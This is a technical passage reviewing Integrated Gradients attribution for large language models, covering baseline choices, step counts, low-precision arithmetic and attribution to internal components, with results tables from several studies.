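Sundararajan and colleagues recommended setting every embedding to zero in the baseline. They admitted that, unlike a black image, this is not a valid input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero represents complete unimportance. This argument assumes that an embedding's length affects the output. In the Llama and Qwen families, among others, the first layer rescales each embedding to a standard size before comparing tokens, which removes much of the information about length.

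The alternatives have problems of their own:

| Baseline | Construction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Every number in every embedding is 0 | Corresponds to no token |
| Padding | The token that fills up short prompts | Models usually ignore it in training, so its embedding may mean little |
| End of sequence | The token that marks the end of a text | A real token, but a prompt made only of such tokens is very unusual |
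| Mask | The token that hides a word during training | Exists only in models trained to fill in hidden words |
| Average | The mean embedding of the vocabulary or of ordinary text | Corresponds to no token, and common words dominate an average over ordinary text |
| Reference prompts | Other real texts | Lengths differ, and the result depends on which texts the user picks |

*XU-RS* compares three baselines on a small scale. The score is the width of the range of probabilities that a classifier, built on a language model, gives for an answer. The researchers wrote pairs of fictional medical cases, with and without a test result that distinguishes between two diagnoses. For four pairs, they explained the version with the result, using Expected Gradients with different numbers of samples:

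| Baseline | Median completeness gap | Median agreement between token rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | 0.643 | 0.984 |
| Prompts from the training data | 0.065 | 0.995 |
| The same case without the test result | 0.014 | 1.000 |

The score runs from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.643 is very large, but the token rankings hardly changed with the number of samples. Four cases are too few to tell how large the gaps usually are.

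Using the paired case as the baseline caused a different problem. Integrated Gradients subtracts embeddings position by position, but the two prompts have different lengths. The researchers therefore had to align the matching text, pad the remaining positions and sometimes drop or repeat tokens, which changed the baseline's score. In one case, adding the test result narrowed the range by 0.479 when the model was run on both original prompts, but widened it by 0.003 relative to the aligned baseline. The attributions added up almost exactly to that increase, so they passed the completeness check even though they explained the wrong difference. Running the model on the baseline before and after these changes reveals the problem without any gradients.

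The baseline also changed how important the test result appeared. In the same case, the test result's eight tokens received 2% of the total attribution, measured by length, when the baseline came from the training prompts, and 53% when it was the paired prompt. The second figure is high partly because tokens that match the baseline receive no attribution.

### Large gradients near zero

Liu and colleagues examined the path from a zero baseline. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open model, predicted that the person in a sentence was a "liberal". The plain gradient pointed to the word "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients obscured it by giving disproportionately large scores to tokens near the start of the sentence.

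They traced this to the gradients along the path. At α of about 0.01, where the prompt is almost all zeros, the gradients are so large that they dominate the integral, and they shrink roughly exponentially from the first token onwards. They linked this pattern to attention sinks. Attention combines information from different tokens, and a sink is an early token that receives much of it whatever the token means. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

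The rescaling in the first layer probably accounts for part of their size. Take an embedding with only two numbers and let the score be the first number after rescaling:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂² + 0.01)

Software adds a small constant, here 0.01, to avoid dividing by zero. For the embedding (3, 4) the score is 0.60, and it has already reached 0.56 after the first 5% of the line from zero. The slope in x₁ falls from 10 at the baseline to 0.13 at the input. The right-endpoint rule gives these attributions:

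| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.38 | −1.29 | 0.10 | 1.89 |
| 500 | 1.95 | −1.38 | 0.57 | 2.40 |
| Exact | 1.98 | −1.38 | 0.60 | 2.42 |

A sum with twenty steps misses most of the early rise and gives only a sixth of the total. Even the exact attributions have a length four times their sum, because the two contributions mostly cancel. A ranking by length includes the full size of the parts that cancel.

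Liu and colleagues also compared methods on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA the model has to predict the last word of a story passage, and in the other dataset the last word of an English translation from German. The researchers set the embeddings of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. A larger number here means a larger fall and so a better ranking:

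| Model | Stories: Integrated Gradients | Stories: gradient × input | Translation: Integrated Gradients | Translation: gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

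Gradient × input is the one-step version of the same sum. Using 20 steps instead of one made the ranking clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons and clearly better in one, and took about 20 times as much computation. In the remaining eleven comparisons, the best average came from one of the paper's proposed methods, which also need only one gradient.

Liu and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models. Their table supports a milder claim, because the method always beat a random ranking and matched gradient × input on both Qwen models. They also used twenty right-endpoint steps, which may have left a large numerical error. But they deleted tokens by setting them to zero, which should favour a method with a zero baseline. When they used padding embeddings instead, the method's one win, for Gemma-3 4B on translation, disappeared. The results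 are strong evidence against combining a zero baseline, few steps and scores based on length, but not against every use of the method on text.

### Where the method has worked

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) used the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. They asked four models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer questions and explain their answers. They then showed each model the five words with the largest attributions and asked it to revise its explanation three times.

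The test of the explanations inserted an adjective or adverb into a question. An explanation counted as unfaithful if the answer changed but the explanation did not mention the new word. The attributions reduced the share of unfaithful explanations from 54.8% to 36.3%, so they evidently contained useful information, but two methods that needed less computation did about as well. Picking the five words by the model's attention weights gave 36.0%, and asking the model to name the important words gave 37.2%.

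Aswal and Hudelot studied a diffusion language model, using a baseline that masks the prompt and keeps whatever the model has generated so far. Masks suit such a model because it starts from masked tokens and fills them in over many rounds, so its training includes masked text. They applied Integrated Gradients to the activations, the numbers that the network computes inside each layer, instead of to the embeddings.

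In one task, the answer followed from a chain of facts mixed with irrelevant ones. The attributions concentrated on the correct chain well above chance, and did so about equally whether the model answered correctly or wrongly. This is evidence that its errors did not come from relying on the irrelevant facts. Aswal and Hudelot treat such findings as hypotheses to confirm by intervening on the model.

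### Paths through real words

Another response is to keep the baseline but replace the straight path with a nonlinear one, as researchers have done for images. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), Sanyal and Ren choose points along the path that are close to the embeddings of real words. At each step, the algorithm selects a word near the current point as an anchor, then adjusts the anchor's embedding so that each coordinate moves in only one direction between the input and the baseline.

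This brings each token closer to something the model has seen, but the tokens move independently, so the intermediate sentences may make no sense. Neighbouring words can also lie far apart, and the resulting long steps make the finite sum less accurate.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023), by Joseph Enguehard, describes a method that moves one word at a time from a baseline, such as the mask token, to its own embedding, while all the other words stay in place. By completeness, the attributions of the components of that word's embedding add up to F(x) minus the score with the word replaced by its baseline. Running the model twice gives this total exactly, without gradients. The totals share a weakness with deleting features one at a time, because two words that are each enough for the prediction both get 0.

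### How many steps text needs

Wang and Atanasova tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on 100 examples from each of three datasets. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness gap changed little beyond about 500 steps. For Qwen, the gap varied more and shrank more slowly, which they suspect is due to a difference in architecture that they do not identify. They therefore used 1,000 steps for Qwen and 500 for the other models, which are twenty and ten times Captum's default. The calculation must be repeated for every token of the answer.

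*XU-RS* uses a similar number of points, 512 to 2,048 per baseline. The explanation that used them averaged over 128 training prompts and took 73,216 gradients, not counting earlier trials. The gap for individual prompts, before averaging, had a mean of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.025.

By contrast, Aswal and Hudelot obtained their results with 12 steps but used 1,000 steps to check completeness. They ran the check at 72 combinations of layer and round, and no gap exceeded 0.8%. If the gap is inversely proportional to the number of steps, the largest would be about 66% with 12 steps. Conclusions drawn from averages over hundreds of examples may hold despite errors of that size, but the check does not show that they do.

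### Low-precision arithmetic

Large models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory, which adds rounding errors that more steps cannot remove. Of the two common formats, FP16 keeps about three significant digits but cannot represent numbers above 65,504. BF16 covers about the same range as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but keeps only two or three digits. One attribution calculation for Llama-2 in *XU-RS* produced infinite or undefined values in FP16 and finite ones in BF16.

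Coarse rounding also limits how many steps are useful. Between 0.5 and 1, BF16 values are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004. With 500 steps, the positions on the line are 0.002 apart, so if the software stores them in BF16, the 250 positions in that half of the line round to about 128 distinct values. Storing the positions in 32 bits helps only partly if the interpolated embeddings are still in BF16.

BF16 rounding also affects the completeness check. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding alone can shift a logit of about 20 by up to 0.06. If the completeness gap stops shrinking as the step count grows, the remaining gap may therefore be due to rounding.

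*XU-RS* switched to 32-bit arithmetic for its most demanding completeness checks, as did Aswal and Hudelot. With the paired prompts in *XU-RS*, the largest gap fell to about 0.00001. The researchers also increased the number of steps, so the effect of precision alone is unknown. Repeating a few explanations in 32 bits with the same number of steps would measure that effect for a given model.

### Attribution inside the model

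Researchers who study how a language model works often want to attribute its output to its internal components. The standard experiment, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's activation with the one from the second prompt, and records how much the score for "Paris" falls. Each component needs its own run, and a large model has thousands of components.

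Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the difference between each component's two activations by the gradient of the score. This is gradient × input with the activation on the contrasting prompt as the baseline, so saturation can cause it to miss important components.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), by Hanna and colleagues, addresses this by averaging the slopes over several points between the two prompts' embeddings. The method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, scores edges, the connections from one component u to a later component v:

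score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂(input of v)

Here a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the two prompts, and the sum runs over the m interpolated prompts. The contrasting prompt is an attractive baseline because it is real text and the comparison isolates the one difference between the prompts. But the interpolated prompts are still artificial. The activations do not move in a straight line when the embeddings do, so the scores may not add up to the change in F.

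Without a contrasting prompt, the choice of baseline is as unsettled inside the model as it is for text. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, tested several baselines in BERT-base on 1,700 sentences with 32 steps. They computed attributions for a whole layer, then separately for its attention part and the rest, and measured how well the combined parts matched the whole.

Suzuki and colleagues found a smallest mismatch of 0.77 with a zero baseline for the whole layer. It fell to 0.21 when the baseline gave every token the representation of the token whose output they were explaining. But that token then equals its own baseline, so its attribution is automatically 0. After they estimated its missing share for the whole layer, the smallest mismatch was 0.78. They warn against comparing these figures across baselines. Agreement between two calculations also doesn't show that their baseline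 represents absence.

Studies of internal components tend to use very few steps, because each step requires a forward and backward pass through the whole model for every prompt, and researchers average over many prompts. They also need less precision, since they mostly want to know which components matter most and can check the top candidates by patching.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) report in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* how the result changes with the step count. They trained versions of Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with fixed preferences. Each version learned its character through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. All the versions chose well, but only half could also report the preferences accurately. They computed attributions for each adapter's outputs, once for choosing and once for reporting, and measured how similar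 the two sets were.

The baseline is the same model with the adapter switched off, which represents absence well because it is the model before it learned that character. The method raises the adapter's strength from 0 to 1 and takes gradients at the midpoints of equal intervals. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions at partial strength differ from those at full strength. It reaches its minimum of 0 at full strength, where its slope is also 0, so a single step taken there would give every part of the adapter an attribution of 0.

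With seven steps, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26. The researchers then repeated the analysis with fewer steps:

| Steps | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
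| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

For 64 versions, two tasks and 50 prompts per task, using seven steps instead of 500 reduces the number of gradients from 3.2 million to 44,800.

Atkinson and colleagues consider the estimate stable from four steps onwards. The difference is clearly above zero from there on, as their argument requires, but it falls with every added step, and they did not test enough steps to show where it settles. Testing only neighbouring step counts can mislead, because two and three steps both give 0.10, less than half the values from four steps onwards.
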